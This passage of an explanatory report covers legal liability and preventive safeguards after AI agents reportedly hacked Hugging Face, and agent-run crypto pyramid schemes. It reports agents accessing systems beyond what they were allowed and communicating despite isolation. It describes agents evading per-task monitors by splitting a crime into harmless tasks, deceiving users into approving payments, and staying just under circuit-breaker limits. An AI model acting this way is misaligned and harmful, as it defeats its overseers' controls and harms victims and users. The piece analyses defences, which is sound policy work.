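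The most direct civil test is a suit that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, filed against OpenAI in California on 29 September. According to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, LASST alleges that OpenAI's agents knowingly entered Hugging Face's systems, and that employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". LASST points out that OpenAI disabled protections and gave the agents tasks they couldn't solve as intended. It wants a court order against further unauthorised access. OpenAI calls the suit meritless, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

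A California law signed in 2025 stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own, but LASST still has to prove its case. The agents didn't hack LASST, and Hugging Face isn't a party to the suit. LASST says it can sue because it had to divert staff and money to respond to the incident. If the judge disagrees, the case could end without a ruling on who is responsible for an agent's actions.

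Governments have also begun to act. The Indian Express' *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?* reports that Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety measures approved by an outside group. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating possible liability for harm to consumers, and California's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI.

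Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would apply the federal hacking law to people who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage. Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they failed to provide reasonable safeguards for an agent they knew, or had reason to know, could hack. This would largely remove the need to prove that a developer intended a particular attack. But the bill wouldn't cover a pyramid scheme that involved no hacking. It had not passed by 9 November.

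Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act may be more useful to the victims of such a scheme. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

### Limits on the wallet

Liability might make people more careful, but it mostly applies after the harm. The table gives a rough judgement of how much each preventive measure would help, depending on who controls the agent.

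| Measure | User wants no crime | User wants a crime | Nobody in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending limits and human approval | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Verified identities for agents | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Identity checks by exchanges and hosts | Weak | Moderate | Moderate |
| Freezing stablecoins | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Monitoring of agents and groups | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
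| Circuit breakers | Moderate | Weak | Weak |

*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2026) calls for research on several such measures, including spending limits, but presents no data on how well they work. If an agent can spend only $50 a day, a mistake or a planted instruction can't empty the wallet at once. The limit would do less against a pyramid scheme, which takes in money from victims. An agent could also still hire two workers a day with $50, at the median pay on RentAHuman.

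A wallet can require a second signature before it pays. Marino and Juels suggest that another trusted agent could provide it. That agent should probably run on a different model, because copies may make the same mistake or fall for the same planted text. A human signer has better reason to be suspicious but works slowly. If an agent made one payment a minute, a person would have to approve 1,440 payments a day, which would take 12 hours at 30 seconds each. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told the Senate that people often can't supervise agents in detail because the agents act so quickly and do so much (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

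It would be more practical to ask for approval only when a payment is large or the recipient is new. Even then, people can approve the wrong thing, as Bybit's chief executive did before the $1.5 billion theft. Marino and Juels warn that an agent might deceive its user into approving a payment without proper thought.

They also propose reversible payments and kill switches for smart contracts that agents create. A kill switch could stop a pyramid scheme from collecting money after the agent had gone. But developers have to build the switch in beforehand, and an agent with access to ordinary blockchain tools could publish a contract without one. Reversible payments would help victims, but sellers would have to wait to be sure of keeping the money.

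### Knowing who is behind an agent

A verified identity would link an agent to a person or company that is responsible for it. This would make it harder for a cheat to return under a new name and would give victims someone to sue. It wouldn't stop a verified agent from committing a crime.

A public registry could reduce privacy by letting strangers see everything that a person's agent buys, including medicine or political books. A better system might prove to a seller that someone is responsible for the agent, and reveal that person's name only if a court orders it. Someone would still have to check the names, which would burden a hobbyist with one agent more than it would a bank.

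Exchanges and hosts can instead check their customers' identities. Agents had particular trouble with identity checks in tests of self-replication, which is some evidence that these checks hinder ownerless agents. They do little to stop an agent that uses an account its owner opened. Marino and Juels note that some exchanges enforce the rules poorly or operate where there are none. An agent on a hijacked computer also doesn't need to pass a host's checks.

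Stablecoin issuers can act after the money has moved. By Binance's count, Circle, Tether and other companies froze or intercepted around 45 per cent of what thieves took from the exchange in October 2026. This suggests freezing can work on a large scale, although the issuers were responsible for only part of that total. But Binance had noticed the theft within hours, and issuers are less likely to hear about thousands of small frauds in time. Marino and Juels suggest that issuers could also demand evidence of human approval, such as a fingerprint or face scan on a phone, before letting an unusual payment through. Both powers let a private company block an innocent person's money, and they don't apply to bitcoin or ether.

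### Watching the group

An agent can get past a monitor that checks tasks one at a time by dividing a crime into harmless tasks. Registering a company and renting a hall are both legal, so a monitor would have to connect such tasks to notice the pyramid scheme. If the agents came from several companies, it would need records from all of them. Those records contain customers' private business, and sharing them could also raise competition concerns. Hawley has rejected proposals that he says would exempt AI companies from antitrust law and let them collaborate.

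Marino and Juels suggest looking for signs of agents in blockchain payments. Many ordinary programs also trade day and night, so such a search would produce false alarms. Monitoring is easier inside one company. OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have caught the Hugging Face attack more than a day early. This is encouraging, but the company made the claim after the event and about its own system.

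A circuit breaker stops activity automatically when it crosses a set limit. In the Hugging Face case, a rule that paused the test when supposedly isolated agents began writing to each other could have ended the attack on its first evening. The rule would not have depended on staff recognising the danger, which they had failed to do in June.

Circuit breakers can backfire. China introduced one for its whole stock market on 4 January 2016 and suspended it four days later, after it had halted trading twice. Critics thought investors had rushed to sell before the halt. Agents that knew the limit might similarly rush to act before a halt or stay just below the limit, and a vandal could trigger the breaker on purpose to stop lawful agents from working.

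MacCleery proposes isolating agents so that a breach can't spread, and keeping a plain-language log of their actions. The log could also help a court decide whether a user had been careless. All these safeguards are easiest to avoid with an open model, because anyone who runs it can remove the monitor and the log. Measures at exchanges, hosts and stablecoin issuers still work, since they don't depend on the model.

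### Yampolskiy's ban

Yampolskiy thinks safeguards like these only delay the problem. In the interview with The Great Simplification, he said we should never build general superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than all of humanity in every domain. "A pause is not enough," he said. He would have developers stop training models on all available data to make them as capable as possible, and instead build narrow tools, such as a program that only predicts how proteins fold.

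A ban on superintelligence would prevent criminal agents from becoming much more capable, but courts and safeguards would still have to deal with the present ones. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not superintelligent, and people could keep using today's general models, including open ones they have already downloaded. Narrow tools such as protein-folding programs can't run pyramid schemes, so a world with only narrow tools would have little to fear from criminal agents. But to create that world, governments would have to forbid general agents that many people already find useful.

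He says that stopping is easy because "you don't have to do anything", but that any company that stopped alone would lose its place to a competitor. He therefore wants the United States and China to press the leading developers to stop together. He thinks the two countries' leaders have a selfish reason to agree, since whoever builds a superintelligence would lose power to it. That argument works only on leaders who believe that control is impossible, because a leader who thinks his own country could control a superintelligence has a reason to build it first.
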